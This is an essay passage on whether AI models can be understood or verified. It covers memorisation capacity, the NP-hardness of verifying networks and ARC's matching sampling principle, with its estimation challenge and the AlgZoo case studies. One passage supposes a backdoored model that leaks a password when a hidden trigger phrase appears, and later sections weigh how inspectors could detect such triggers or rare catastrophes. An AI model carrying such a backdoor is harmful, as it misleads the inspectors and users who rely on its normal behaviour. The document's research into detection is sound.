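Suzuki and Wang's inequality bounds complexity minus surprise, which is also a measure of memorisation. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured it directly in *How much do language models memorize?* They trained small language models, with between 100,000 and 20 million parameters, on strings of 64 tokens. They drew each token at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits and each string 704. Learning one random string doesn't help a model predict another, so if its surprise on a training string falls below 704 bits, its weights must contain information about that string.

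Morris and colleagues added up these savings over all the strings in a dataset. The total grew with the size of the dataset until it reached a plateau, which they took as the model's capacity. This capacity averaged 3.51 bits per parameter for weights stored in 16 bits, with individual models ranging from 2.86 to 3.94, and 3.83 bits per parameter for weights stored in 32 bits. Doubling the bits per weight thus added only about a third of a bit of capacity per parameter. These figures are lower bounds, because models trained with a better method might have stored more.

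The largest model for which they list a capacity has 6.86 million parameters and memorised about 25 million bits. If the strings were truly random, a completely faithful explanation of this model would need at least 3 MB or so, because anyone who had it could use it to shorten the description of the strings by 25 million bits. The weight file is 13.7 MB. Most of the explanation's length would go on the strings, so a clever account of the mechanism could not make it much shorter.

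However, the strings probably weren't random in the sense Kolmogorov complexity requires. Morris and colleagues generated the strings and the starting weights from random seeds, short numbers that a program expands into long sequences that look random. The seeds and the training code, a few kilobytes altogether, determine every string. They also determine every weight if the computer repeats its arithmetic exactly. The model's complexity could thus be a thousand times lower than 3 MB, and Chaitin's theorem explains why no statistical test on the strings could have ruled this out.

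To recover the weights from this short description, an inspector would have to train the model again for a million steps, with 2,048 strings in each. By the rule of six FLOPs per parameter per token, this takes about 5 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOPs, compared with about 14 million to process one token with the finished model. The inspector would also learn nothing from the description about how the model recalls a string. If an explanation has to be usable in a reasonable time, 3 MB is a more realistic minimum.

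At 3.6 bits per parameter, the reference model could hold about 3.6 GB of memorised data. This extrapolates from models hundreds of times smaller, and other methods give lower figures:

| Source | Bits per parameter | What the experiment measured | Capacity of 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | about 3.6 | random strings, small models trained from scratch | 3.6 GB |
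| Allen-Zhu and Li | about 2 | made-up facts | 2 GB |
| *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) | 2.00, a lower bound | random strings, small set of weights added to a trained model | 2 GB |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) | 0.78 | random labels, small models trained from scratch | 0.8 GB |

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines the first two figures into a range of two to four bits. The lowest figure comes from 96 training runs that followed the approach of Morris and colleagues but used random labels, so the result depends a good deal on the task. Another reason the adapter experiments are conservative is that they don't count strings a model has only partly learned.

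None of these numbers is the compressed size of a real language model. When Morris and colleagues trained models on ordinary text, memorisation rose until the models reached capacity, then fell as they began to learn reusable patterns. A description of what such a model does has to include those patterns as well as whatever it has memorised. To be completely faithful, it also has to include fine numerical detail. Lossless compression of the reference model still leaves about 11 bits per weight, and much of the difference from 3.6 may be digits that shift the output probabilities slightly without storing anything anyone would want explained.

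Engineers can compress a network further if they accept small changes in its behaviour. Morris and colleagues mention that rounding weights to fewer than two bits each can preserve much of a model's usefulness, though coarse rounding did lower the reference model's test scores. SparseGPT, a 2023 method that prunes weights by setting them to zero, removed about half the weights of large language models with little loss of accuracy. If each weight starts at 16 bits, this leaves an average of about nine bits per original weight, eight to store the surviving half and one to mark which weights survived.

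Distillation trains a smaller network to imitate a larger one. DistilBERT, which Hugging Face released in 2019, has 40% fewer parameters than the language model it imitates and kept about 97% of that model's performance on language tests. But a distilled network has its own weights to explain, and it may reach similar answers by different steps.

These methods make networks perhaps two to ten times smaller, which still leaves them far too large for a person to take in. Suzuki and Wang calculate that a person reading at average speed, day and night, would get through about four billion bits a year, so 3.6 GB would take seven years. They also cite the world record for reciting pi, 70,000 digits, which is less than 30 kilobytes.

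### Can a person grasp a large model?

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out a network's internal mechanisms in detail, has given little insight into AI behaviour after years of effort. They attribute this to a mistaken founding assumption, that a large model can be compressed into an explanation small enough for a person to grasp. Two months before they wrote, Google DeepMind announced that it was giving less priority to sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite a model's activations in terms of a large dictionary of features. These dictionaries can be larger than the model.

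Measurements of capacity support the view that a complete explanation of a neural network can be too long for a person to hold in mind. If a model the size of the reference model has memorised even one gigabyte of unrelated facts, no faithful account of all its behaviour fits in a human head. This limit applies to human memory, though, and a machine the same size as the target can easily store a gigabyte.

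Their critics can reply that people rarely need the complete account. A telephone directory with a million entries contains tens of millions of bits that no rule could shorten much, yet anyone can understand that it lists names alphabetically with a number beside each. A language model might similarly use a compact mechanism to retrieve its large store of facts. This is an open question, and the length theorems can't settle it because they concern only the total length of the rule and the data together.

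Partial accounts can also be valuable. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, noted in an April 2025 essay that models have become good at predicting DNA and protein sequences from patterns that people often find hard to understand. He cited recent research in which interpretability helped make sense of them. A biologist who learns one such pattern has gained something even if the rest of the model stays obscure. Hendrycks and Hiscott could accept this and still doubt that such findings would ever add up to an understanding of the whole model.

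The reply is weakest when the omitted details matter. Suppose someone has trained a model to leak a password when a certain phrase appears in the input and to behave normally otherwise. A short account of its normal behaviour would be accurate on almost every input but would leave out the fact that a security inspector needs. The difficulty is finding the phrase, or proving that there isn't one, even though the phrase might take just 100 bits to write down.

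## The computing cost of establishing a property

The direct way to prove that the reference model has no hidden trigger phrase of 100 bits, or about six tokens, is to run it on all 2<sup>100</sup> (about 10<sup>30</sup>) phrases of that length. That would take about 10<sup>41</sup> FLOPs, more than 10<sup>17</sup> times as many as training took. The alternative is to reason from the weights about many inputs at once, which researchers call verification.

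### How the cases multiply

Research on verification mostly concerns networks that use the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. Each neuron applies this function to a number, and the neuron is on if that number is positive and off otherwise. Once an inspector assumes which neurons are on, only multiplication and addition remain, so the output is a linear formula, and a program can find its largest value quickly.

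Suppose a network takes two inputs, a and b, each between −1 and 1. It has two neurons, max(0, a + b) and max(0, a − b), and its output is their sum. To prove that the output never exceeds 2, an inspector can go through the four combinations:

| First neuron | Second neuron | Output | Largest output |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | 2a | 2 |
| on | off | a + b | 2 |
| off | on | a − b | 2 |
| off | off | 0 | 0 |

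Four short calculations settle the claim for infinitely many inputs. But ten neurons have up to 1,024 on-off combinations, and 300 neurons have up to 2<sup>300</sup>, or about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup>. Often only some of these can occur. For example, a single layer of 300 neurons with two inputs can produce at most 45,151 combinations. With 300 inputs, all 2<sup>300</sup> can occur. Good verification programs rule out many combinations at once, but no known method avoids exponential growth in computing time for every network.

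An inspector can save time by treating the neurons separately. Each neuron in the example is at most 2, so the output is at most 4. This limit is correct but too loose to prove the claim. The first neuron reaches 2 only if b = 1 and the second only if b = −1, so they can't both reach 2. In a deep network, the limits tend to get looser with each layer until they are useless.

### NP-completeness

Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that deciding whether a ReLU network can violate a given property is NP-complete. Marco Sälzer and Martin Lange showed in 2021 that this holds even for networks with a single layer of neurons.

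A problem is in the class NP if a "yes" answer can be confirmed quickly, given the right evidence. Here the evidence is an input that violates the property, and running the network once confirms it. A problem in NP is NP-complete if every other problem in NP can be quickly translated into it. Verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete in this sense, so a fast method that worked for all of them would also solve many scheduling, routing and code-breaking problems. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, but nobody has proved it.

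The translation is simple for one well-known puzzle, in which each variable is yes (1) or no (0) and a solution has to meet a list of conditions such as "a or b or not c". This condition fails only if a = 0, b = 0 and c = 1. The neuron max(0, c − a − b) outputs 1 in that case and 0 in the other seven. With one such neuron for each condition, the outputs add up to the number of conditions that fail.

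The network might also receive fractional inputs such as 0.5, so it needs a penalty for them. Adding x − max(0, 2x − 1) to the output for each variable x works, because this term is zero if x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The network's output is then zero exactly when its inputs solve the puzzle. A puzzle with 300 variables and 1,300 conditions becomes a network with 1,600 neurons, which takes fewer than 10,000 arithmetic operations to run. But proving that its output is always above zero means proving that the puzzle has no solution.

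A somewhat larger inspector would help little on problems like this. If a method has to check every combination of neurons, each added neuron doubles the work, so an inspector with a thousand times as much computing power can handle only about ten more neurons (2<sup>10</sup> is 1,024).

### Finding circuits

Interpretability researchers often look for a circuit, a small part of a network that produces some behaviour by itself. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) worked out how hard many versions of this search are for multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). These networks alternate between multiplying by a matrix of weights and applying a simple nonlinear function.

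One version of the search is for a circuit of at most k neurons that gives the same output as the whole network on a particular input. Testing a candidate takes one run, but a network with 1,000 neurons has about 2.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> possible circuits of ten neurons. If the circuit has to agree with the network on every input, testing even one candidate is a verification problem, which requires its own search for an input where the two differ.

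Adolfi and colleagues proved that many of these searches are intractable, assuming the standard conjectures of complexity theory. They also proved that many versions have no method whose running time grows exponentially with the size of the circuit but only modestly with the size of the network, which would have made small circuits easier to find. Settling for a nearly optimal circuit often doesn't make the search easier either.

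Some more modest searches are fast. For instance, an inspector can look for a circuit that works on a given input and contains at least one neuron it can't do without. Removing neurons in a fixed order leads from the whole network, which works, to an empty one, which presumably doesn't, so at some point removing one more neuron breaks the circuit. By halving the range with each test, the inspector can find such a point among 1,000 neurons in about ten tests. The resulting circuit need not be small, and a different order might give a different one, but the inspector still learns something true about the network.

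### Worst cases and trained networks

These theorems concern the worst case. If the conjectures behind them hold, no method is both fast and correct for every network and every property, but a particular network may still be easy to verify. Engineers routinely solve puzzles like those described above with millions of variables when the puzzles come from chip design, because real chips have regularities that a program can exploit. A trained network may have such regularities too. Even without them, a property that holds by a wide margin may be provable with loose limits, as "the output never exceeds 5" is in the two-neuron example. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) pursues automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees despite the worst-case results.

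The usual training procedure doesn't make networks easy to verify, because it adjusts the weights to improve the outputs and rewards ease of verification only if engineers add that to the objective. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some networks could have properties that no inspector could find in a feasible amount of computing time. The theorems therefore don't establish how hard a typical language model is to verify, and researchers have to find out by trying.

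### Finding a proof and checking it

An inspector that can't find a proof may still be able to check one. Suppose that someone with a powerful computer claims that the puzzle with 300 variables and 1,300 conditions has no solution, and points to four of the conditions:

- a or b
- a or not b
- not a or b
- not a or not b

A person can check this by hand. There are four ways to choose a and b, and each violates one of the four conditions, so the other 298 variables don't matter. The output of the corresponding network is therefore above zero for every input. The checker doesn't need to trust the other party or know how they found the four conditions. In a harder puzzle, the contradiction might involve hundreds of conditions and take a computer months to find, but each step of the proof would still be easy to check.

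The checker can therefore be far smaller than the finder, and smaller than the target if it can read the weights as needed. However, some true claims may have no short proof. Most computer scientists expect that proving some puzzles unsolvable requires an extremely long proof.

A checker can verify more if it can question whoever supplies the answer. Around 1990, complexity theorists showed that a checker who asks a series of random questions can confirm the exact number of inputs for which a logic circuit outputs 1, with a negligible chance of being fooled. An inspector could in principle use this method to confirm how often a small network breaks a rule. But the party answering the questions may need exponential computing time, so the method helps only if someone has enough computing power to find the answer.

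### The matching sampling principle

Many safety questions concern how often something happens, and sampling can answer these if the event isn't too rare. If a model gave out a password on one in a billion inputs, a test of three billion random inputs would have about a 95% chance of catching it at least once. For ten-token inputs to the reference model, that test would take about 5 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOPs, or roughly 1/1,500 of the computation used in training. For the same chance of catching an event a million times rarer, the test would need a million times as many inputs and FLOPs.

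The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety. Its *Competing with sampling* sets out a plan to do better than sampling by using the weights. The paper illustrates the plan with a catastrophe that happens only if three independent conditions hold at once, each with a probability of one in a million. The catastrophe has a probability of 10<sup>−18</sup>, so measuring it by sampling would take about 10<sup>18</sup> inputs. An inspector who knows about the three conditions can estimate each probability separately and multiply the results, which takes about three million inputs.

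Real networks have much more complicated structure, so ARC proposes a general conjecture, the matching sampling principle. It concerns an estimator, a program that estimates a network's average output. The network receives two inputs: a context c, which acts as a question about the network, and a random input x. For every network architecture there should be an estimator, and for every setting of the weights an explanation, that meet these requirements:

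- The explanation is no longer than a constant times the weights.
- The estimator, which reads the weights, the explanation and the context, takes no longer than a constant times the time needed to run the network on N random inputs.
- Its squared error, averaged over random contexts, is no greater than the expected squared error of averaging those N runs.
- The estimator is mechanistic, meaning that it deduces its answer from the structure of the network.

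The same explanation has to work for every N. The expected squared error of sampling is the variance of the output divided by N, so an estimator allowed 10,000 runs must reduce its squared error to 1/10,000 of the variance.

The context prevents the estimator from simply copying the answer out of the explanation. This was possible in ARC's first version of the principle, which had only one average to estimate. With 100 yes-or-no inputs as the context, there are about 10<sup>30</sup> possible questions, and no explanation of the permitted length can list all the answers, so the explanation has to contain something that helps with questions in general.

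The principle concerns whether an explanation exists, which is of little use if nobody can find it. ARC therefore has a second version, in which a program builds the explanation during training and updates it as the weights change. The program may take at most a constant times the training time. If it took exactly as long as training, the total computing time would double, which ARC considers a small sacrifice to avoid a catastrophe.

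If the principle is true, an inspector doesn't need to store many more bits than its target. For the reference model, the explanation would take up some constant times 16 GB. The inspector would need far more computing time than one run of the target, but not much more than training took. The principle sets no limit on the constants, whose size matters a great deal in practice.

None of this conflicts with NP-completeness, because the principle doesn't require an estimator to detect a single bad input. Suppose that exactly one of a network's 2<sup>300</sup> possible inputs triggers an alarm. An estimator that always answers "zero" is then as accurate as the principle requires for any N up to about 2<sup>300</sup>. Proving that no such input exists requires a different kind of argument.

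### What makes an estimate mechanistic

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic" but gives an example. A network takes n yes-or-no inputs, and a rough analysis of its weights suggests that its average output is zero. The estimator then runs the network on 100 combinations of inputs and gets 1 every time. A sampling method would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator would answer 100/2<sup>n</sup>, counting the 100 known outputs and keeping the estimate of zero for the rest, because it has found nothing in the network's structure to suggest that they are similar. If the network always outputs 1, ARC expects there to be a short explanation of why, but the estimator may not answer 1 without that explanation.

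Mechanistic estimators can still run the network. ARC describes a logic circuit with 100 inputs that outputs 1 on about 49% of them, although a simple analysis suggests 50%. Around 10,000 samples are enough to notice the difference. Suppose the circuit depends only on its first ten inputs and outputs 1 on 49% of their 1,024 combinations. Given an explanation that only ten inputs matter, the estimator could run all 1,024 combinations and get the exact answer. With time for only 512, it would treat the rest as evenly split. Its expected squared error would be about a quarter of sampling's, so knowing the structure helps, but not by much.

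This is why the principle requires estimators only to match sampling. In the worst case, whatever the known structure doesn't explain is effectively random, and the estimator has to compute it piece by piece. ARC hopes that an estimator that does as well as sampling on every network will do far better on trained ones, because they have more structure.

People may not be able to read the explanations. ARC expects neural networks to contain mathematical structures far too complicated for people to fully understand. The explanation would be written in a formal language for a program to read, and might be as long as the weights and just as hard to follow. If this approach succeeds, it could be used to establish properties over many inputs without giving anyone a short account of how the network works.

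An explanation might also be wrong, and the estimator isn't required to check it. Suppose the training procedure tried billions of random weight settings and kept the one with the most unusual average output. A program that monitored training could report this, but it couldn't give a short proof that the result was a fluke, so the estimator would have to accept the report without proof. ARC considered a version in which the estimator can check the explanation, but it would need to run longer by a factor of the number of weights, which is eight billion for the reference model. ARC doubts this is feasible.

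The principle remains a conjecture, which Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) call bold in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. They point out that if it held in full, an inspector could estimate how often one chess-playing network would beat another by reasoning about the rules and each network's strategies, without having them play.

### Networks with random weights

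In May 2026, Wu and colleagues published a method for estimating a given network's average output over normally distributed random inputs. It beats sampling on wide MLPs with random weights, which is the state of a network before training. The method calculates how the distribution of the activations changes from layer to layer, without running the network.

For a single neuron, the calculation is short. If z follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, the average of max(0, z) is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. An estimate from 10,000 sampled values of z would typically be off by about 0.006.

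In later layers the distribution is no longer exactly normal, but in a wide network it stays close to normal because each neuron adds up the outputs of many others. The method tracks the difference using numbers called cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the neurons' averages, and the second-order ones are their variances and covariances, which measure how pairs of neurons vary together. The third-order and higher ones are zero for a normal distribution, so they measure how far the activations depart from it.

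The method starts with the cumulants of the inputs and updates them at each step of the network. The update is exact for multiplication by a weight matrix and approximate for the nonlinear function, where the method leaves out cumulants above some order K. The first-order cumulants after the last layer are the estimate. In networks with n neurons per layer, the squared error falls in proportion to 1/n<sup>K</sup>.

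Wu and colleagues proved that, for networks of fixed depth and width n, the method reaches a squared error of ε<sup>2</sup> in time proportional to n/ε<sup>2</sup>. Sampling takes time proportional to n<sup>2</sup>/ε<sup>2</sup>, so the method is faster by a factor of n, apart from constants that grow quickly with depth. The proof covers networks whose nonlinear functions are polynomials, and it applies only if the required error is at most on the order of 1/n<sup>2</sup>.

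The experiments used ReLU networks, with about 17 billion samples per network to establish the true averages. At width 256 with four hidden layers (the layers between input and output), the best versions beat sampling across computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. In some cases they reached the same error with fewer than 1/100 of the FLOPs. With two hidden layers, the advantage was around 1,000-fold. With eight, the method did worse than sampling once it tracked fourth-order cumulants, though the theory predicts it would beat sampling again at greater width. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* adds that the programs often took longer to run than sampling, since nobody had seriously tried to optimize them for real hardware.

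Rare events are the more relevant test for safety. Wu and colleagues replaced the last nonlinear function with one that outputs 1 only if its input exceeds 3, so the average output was the small probability of that happening. They gave their method about as many FLOPs as it takes to run the network on 5,695 sampled inputs. With that many FLOPs, sampling is worse than guessing zero for events rarer than about one in 5,700. Their method had a relative error below 30% for events 100 times rarer than that.

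The inspector in these experiments uses about as much memory as its target. A table of second-order cumulants for one layer has 256 × 256 entries, as many as one of the network's five weight matrices. The memory needed for a compact form of the third-order cumulants also grows with the square of the width. The inspector uses far more computing time than a single run of the target, but less than an inspector that relies on sampling.

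### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

ARC and the contest platform AIcrowd opened a public competition in May 2026 to improve on these methods. Entrants write a program that receives the weights of a random MLP and a fixed budget of FLOPs and estimates the average output of each neuron in the last layer. AIcrowd lets them use any method, including sampling, although the organisers expected the best methods to use no sampling.

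In the warm-up round, on networks with eight hidden layers, variants of cumulant propagation, which avoids sampling, appeared to do best. In Phase 1, the networks had a width of 256 and 32 layers, and the budget was equal to about 65,000 runs. The best methods in that phase tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026). For Phase 2, the organisers made the networks wider and shallower, with a width of 1,024 and 16 layers, to give cumulant methods a better chance. Phase 2 closes on 17 October 2026, and neither phase had final results by early October.

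In *predicting a network without running*, jamesrahenry, a security engineer who placed 133rd of 311 entrants in Phase 1, described what other teams had published. One team replaced the approximations in the standard formula method with exact values and found that even this version would have placed about fifth. The best sampling methods used the fact that doubling the input to one of these networks doubles its output, so only the direction of the input matters. Several teams sampled 66,048 directions spread almost perfectly evenly. They found a way to combine the results that would have cut the error by a factor of five, but they needed the true answer to find it, and nobody could work it out from the weights.

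jamesrahenry also compared plain versions of the two approaches at different sizes. Formulas beat sampling up to a depth of about 24 layers at width 64 and beyond 48 layers at width 1,024, and the two were almost level at the size used in Phase 1. This is one entrant's measurement, and many of the teams that scored well published nothing. It does suggest that current formulas lose to sampling in deep, narrow networks. The matching sampling principle could still be true, because it claims that good estimators exist, and entrants had only a few weeks to look for them.

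### Trained networks

Training changes the weights in ways that undermine the method. ARC explains that its formulas start from a normal distribution and track the simplest departures from it, but in a trained network a few specific, more complicated departures can matter most. An estimator would need an explanation that identifies which ones to track. ARC compares the problem to a proof by induction, with random networks as the starting case and a single step of training as the part still to be proved.

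One idea is to treat the trained weights as a random draw from a more structured distribution than the original one. The explanation would describe that distribution, in effect compressing the weights. ARC doubts that this works exactly as stated, because a network might begin by scrambling its weights with a function that is easy to compute but hard to reverse. The estimator would then need a compact description of the scrambled result rather than of the weights themselves.

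ARC has made some progress on one simple kind of trained network, with a single, very wide hidden layer and training only for the weights after it. ARC found that the tables of numbers the estimator needs fit in the explanation for such a network, and it believes a program could learn them during training. When ARC described the work, it had not yet found an efficient way to add up the contributions from those tables.

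Wu and colleagues also used only their formulas to train a small network to imitate a larger random one, without running either network on any input. This worked slightly less well than ordinary training with the same number of FLOPs, perhaps because the formulas become less accurate as soon as the weights stop being random. No one has a method that reliably beats sampling on trained networks in general, and ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* describes the problem as difficult even for tiny networks.

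## Small networks that researchers tried to understand completely

A network with 432 weights takes up 1,728 bytes at 32 bits per weight. A researcher with a 16 GB laptop has about nine million times as much memory and can run the network millions of times a second. If inspectors failed to understand large networks only because the inspectors were too small, they should have no trouble with this one. In January 2026, ARC released *AlgZoo*, a set of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters that perform simple tasks on short lists of numbers, and described its progress in understanding three of them. ARC has spent by far the most time on the networks that find the position of the second-largest number.

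Each of these networks reads its list one number at a time and carries the values of a few hidden neurons from step to step. At each step, it multiplies the old neuron values and the new number by weights, adds up the results for each neuron and replaces negative totals with zero. After the last number, one more multiplication by weights gives each position in the list a score, and the position with the highest score is the network's answer. A network with d neurons and a list of n numbers has d weights for the new number, d<sup>2</sup> for the old neuron values and n × d for the scores.

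| Hidden neurons | Length of list | Parameters | Bits at 32 per weight | Accuracy | Does ARC understand it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 320 | about 99.99% | yes |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 1,024 | 98.5% | "more-or-less" |
| 16 | 10 | 432 | 13,824 | 95.3% | no |

The accuracies are for lists of numbers drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.

### Ten parameters

In a list of two numbers, x and then y, the second-largest is the smaller one. The trained network closely resembles an ideal version that ARC wrote by hand after studying it. After the ideal network reads x, neuron A is max(0, x) and neuron B is max(0, −x), so A − B equals x. After it reads y, A is max(0, y − x) and B is max(0, x − y). The first position's score is A − B and the second's is B − A. For the list 3, 5, A is 2 and B is 0, so the first position has the higher score, which is correct because 3 is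 smaller.

In the trained network, the weights have the same signs but slightly different sizes. Without changing any output, ARC rescaled the neurons so that the weights on the incoming number became exactly +1 and −1. It then worked out which neurons are on after the second number. Only one neuron is on if y is far from x, and both are on if y is close to x. This gives three cases when x is positive and three when x is negative. In each case, the second position's score minus the first's is ax − by, where a and b are positive numbers that depend on the weights.

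When only one neuron is on, the sizes of the weights guarantee the right answer. When both are on, the network compares *a·x* with *b·y*, so it can be right on every list only if *a* and *b* are equal, but they differ by about one part in 2,048.

The error rate follows from this difference. On a graph with x across and y up, the correct dividing line is y = x, and the network's is y = (a/b)x. The angle between them is about 1/4,096 of a radian. The network is wrong in the two thin wedges between the lines, one on each side of the origin, which together span about 1/2,048 of a radian. Lists are equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin, and a full circle is 2π radians, so the error rate is about 1/(2π × 2,048), or 1 in 13,000. This is very close to the rate ARC measured. The calculation took a handful of arithmetic operations, whereas sampling would have needed tens of thousands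 of lists to get as close.

### Surprise accounting

ARC judges whether such an account is complete by adding up its surprise, measured in the same bits that Suzuki and Wang use. To someone who knows nothing about the network, 1,000 correct answers in a row would have 1,000 bits of surprise. A good explanation makes those answers unsurprising, but any unlikely facts about the weights that it relies on add their own surprise to the total.

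For the 10-parameter network, ARC counted:

- 14 bits for the signs of the ten weights and for whether each of the four weights between the hidden neurons is larger or smaller than 1 in size
- 4 bits for which of a and b is larger in each of the four cases with one neuron on
- about 22 bits for finding a and b equal to within one part in 2<sup>11</sup> in both of the other cases, at 11 bits each

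The total is about 40 bits. Almost nothing is left over, because the calculation predicts the accuracy nearly exactly.

ARC compares this total with the amount of selection that went into the network. If someone tries 1,024 random networks and keeps the best, the search itself is enough to explain a one-in-1,024 coincidence. ARC considers an explanation complete when its surprise is no greater than the number of bits of selection. Nobody knows this number exactly for a trained network, but it can't exceed the size of the weights, which is 320 bits here. An explanation can be well under that limit and still be incomplete, because the true number may be lower. ARC thinks the total of 40 bits plausibly matches the true number, because training probably had to tune a and b until they almost agreed.

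The method works by checking every case, so it doesn't extend to larger networks. In the 432-parameter network, 16 neurons over ten steps have up to 2<sup>160</sup> on-off combinations. Only some of these can occur, but if checking each case took even one bit, 13,824 cases would take as many bits as the weights contain.

### Thirty-two parameters

ARC therefore looked for shortcuts in the network with four hidden neurons. It found approximate symmetries, which make some cases nearly copies of others, so it checked one case in place of several. It produced two estimates of the network's accuracy, using different symmetries and different amounts of computation. Both estimates are roughly as good as sampling with the same amount of computation.

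ARC says it "more-or-less" has a full understanding of the network, but that this is less clear than for the smaller one. It also used what it had learned to write weights by hand that reach 99.99%, against 98.5% for the trained network. An explanation of the trained network therefore has to account for its mistakes as well as its successes.

### Four hundred and thirty-two parameters

For the network with 16 hidden neurons, ARC looked for groups of neurons with an identifiable function. Neurons 2 and 4 take almost no input from the rest, and their values add up to roughly the largest number so far. At each step, the new value of neuron 2 is roughly the sum of the two neurons' previous values, and the new value of neuron 4 is the amount by which the latest number exceeds that sum, or zero if it doesn't. For the list 3, 1, 5, neuron 2 takes the values 0, 3 and 3, and neuron 4 takes 3, 0 and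 2, so their sums are 3, 3 and 5. This works for a list of any length as long as the largest number is positive.

Three more neurons build on this pair. Neuron 7 measures how far the latest number is below the largest so far. Neuron 6 does the same but leaves out the number just before the latest, and neuron 1 instead leaves out the one before that. Leaving out a number lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the maximum then falls to the second-largest. Values like these therefore contain the information the task requires.

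ARC extended the idea by hand-writing a network that leaves out each of the ten positions in turn. It has 22 hidden neurons and is 99% accurate, compared with 16 neurons and 95.3% for the trained network. But this explains a different network from the trained one, and ARC couldn't match most of the trained network's neurons to those in its own design. ARC's descriptions of the five neurons are also approximate, and the errors are larger for more complex neurons. Most of the other 11 neurons have dense connections, and ARC's partial understanding didn't yield an estimate of the network's accuracy.

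### Why entangled parts cost more

Suppose a network has ten neurons, each on or off. If they form two groups of five that don't affect each other, an inspector can study each group's 32 combinations separately, and the counts add up to 64. If every neuron affects every other, the counts multiply, and the inspector may have to study 32 × 32 = 1,024 combinations. With ten groups of five, the total is 320 if the groups are separate and about 10<sup>15</sup> if every neuron affects every other.

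Modularity, the degree to which a system consists of separate parts, is therefore the best reason to think that a small inspector could understand a large network. An inspector that can hold only one part in memory could study each part in turn, writing down a short summary before moving on. A network a thousand times larger would require about a thousand times as much time but no more working memory.

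For this to work, the summaries have to be shorter than the parts they describe. One such summary is "The sum of neurons 2 and 4 is the largest number so far." It covers all ten steps, and anyone studying neuron 7 can use it without knowing how the pair computes the sum. The pair also hardly responds to the rest of the network, although other neurons respond to it.

No one has yet found such a summary for the other 11 neurons. Even if an inspector could ignore the five sparse neurons, the remaining 11 would have 2,048 on-off combinations at each step, and each step depends on the one before. The network might have a structure that doesn't line up with individual neurons, in which case it looks entangled only because inspectors have divided it up the wrong way.

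### Later attempts

ARC published the 432-parameter network with a challenge to estimate its accuracy from the weights as closely as sampling does with the same amount of computing. An estimator that always returned "95.3%" would be right about this network without explaining anything. ARC therefore suggests adding random noise to the weights and averaging the estimator's squared error over many altered copies.

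Two readers posted partial solutions in the comments on *AlgZoo*. One found that four of the neurons closely follow a formula based on the largest number so far, the second-largest so far, and how long ago the largest appeared. The formula explains 99.2% of the variation in those neurons, though only about 95% for some kinds of list. That reader did not explain how the network tracks the second-largest number's position.

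When Martin Keane set every number in the input except the two largest to zero, the network's accuracy rose to 100%, so all its mistakes come from interference by the other numbers. Disabling almost any neuron sharply reduced the accuracy, but that doesn't prove entanglement, because a machine made of separate parts also breaks when one is removed. Keane found better evidence in two mechanisms that share the same few dimensions of the network's hidden state. One moves the state along a spiral, and the state's angle gives the position of the second-largest number. The other is a correction, about a quarter as large, that distinguishes lists in which the largest number comes first from those in which it comes second.

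A reply asked Keane to turn these observations into a mechanistic estimate of the accuracy. Keane then noticed that, once a large number has arrived, the sequence of neurons that switch on is fairly stable. With that sequence fixed, the rest of the computation is linear, so one matrix can describe it for each pair of positions. Ten positions make 90 ordered pairs, far fewer than 2<sup>160</sup> combinations. If the largest number comes first, three directions account for 94–98% of the variation in the scores. Otherwise a single direction accounts for 87–93%. These percentages are high, but the network is wrong on only 4.7% of lists, and what the description omits could easily determine the output in those cases. Keane's posts don't estimate the accuracy.

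No published method appears to have met ARC's challenge by early October 2026. One commenter on the forum LessWrong claims to predict the exact outputs of AlgZoo networks from their weights, but anyone can get the exact output for a given list by running the network. In a related puzzle, researchers tried to write, by hand, weights that would make a small network memorise random facts. Their weights stored about a tenth as many facts as a trained network of the same size. One of the researchers later reported that AI agents had found weights that did about as well as the trained ones, though he had not finished checking them. Like ARC's 22-neuron design, this would be another network that does the task, and the trained one may work differently.

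### Modular addition

Some much larger networks have been easier to understand. Researchers have studied networks trained on modular addition for years, partly because these networks learn a method that people can describe. The task is to find the remainder when a + b is divided by a number p. Adding hours on a 12-hour clock works this way with p = 12, so five hours after nine is two.

The method treats each number as an angle, marking one of p positions on a circle. Adding the angles for a and b gives the remainder of a + b after division by p, because a full turn returns to the start. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) gives a set of weights that does this in a network with one layer of ReLU neurons. Each neuron adds a wave that depends on a to a wave that depends on b and applies ReLU to the sum. The result is multiplied by a weight for each possible answer c and added to that answer's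 score. These weights also form a wave. The waves for a and b start at random points, called phases, and the wave for c starts at the sum of those phases.

Averaged over all phases, a neuron's vote for c is about 0.135 × cos(2πw(c − a − b)/p), where w is the number of times its wave goes round the circle. If p is prime, the cosine equals its maximum of 1 only at the correct answer. With p = 7 and w = 1, the correct answer gets 0.135 per neuron on average and the closest wrong answers get 0.084. A single neuron may favor a wrong answer, but the average over many neurons converges, so the probability that the network answers correctly approaches 1 as neurons are added.

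A network of this design with p = 101 and 500 neurons has 151,500 weights, about 350 times as many as ARC's largest case study. A few lines of algebra explain why it works. Its neurons don't interact, and they all follow the same formula, so someone who understands one of them mostly understands them all.

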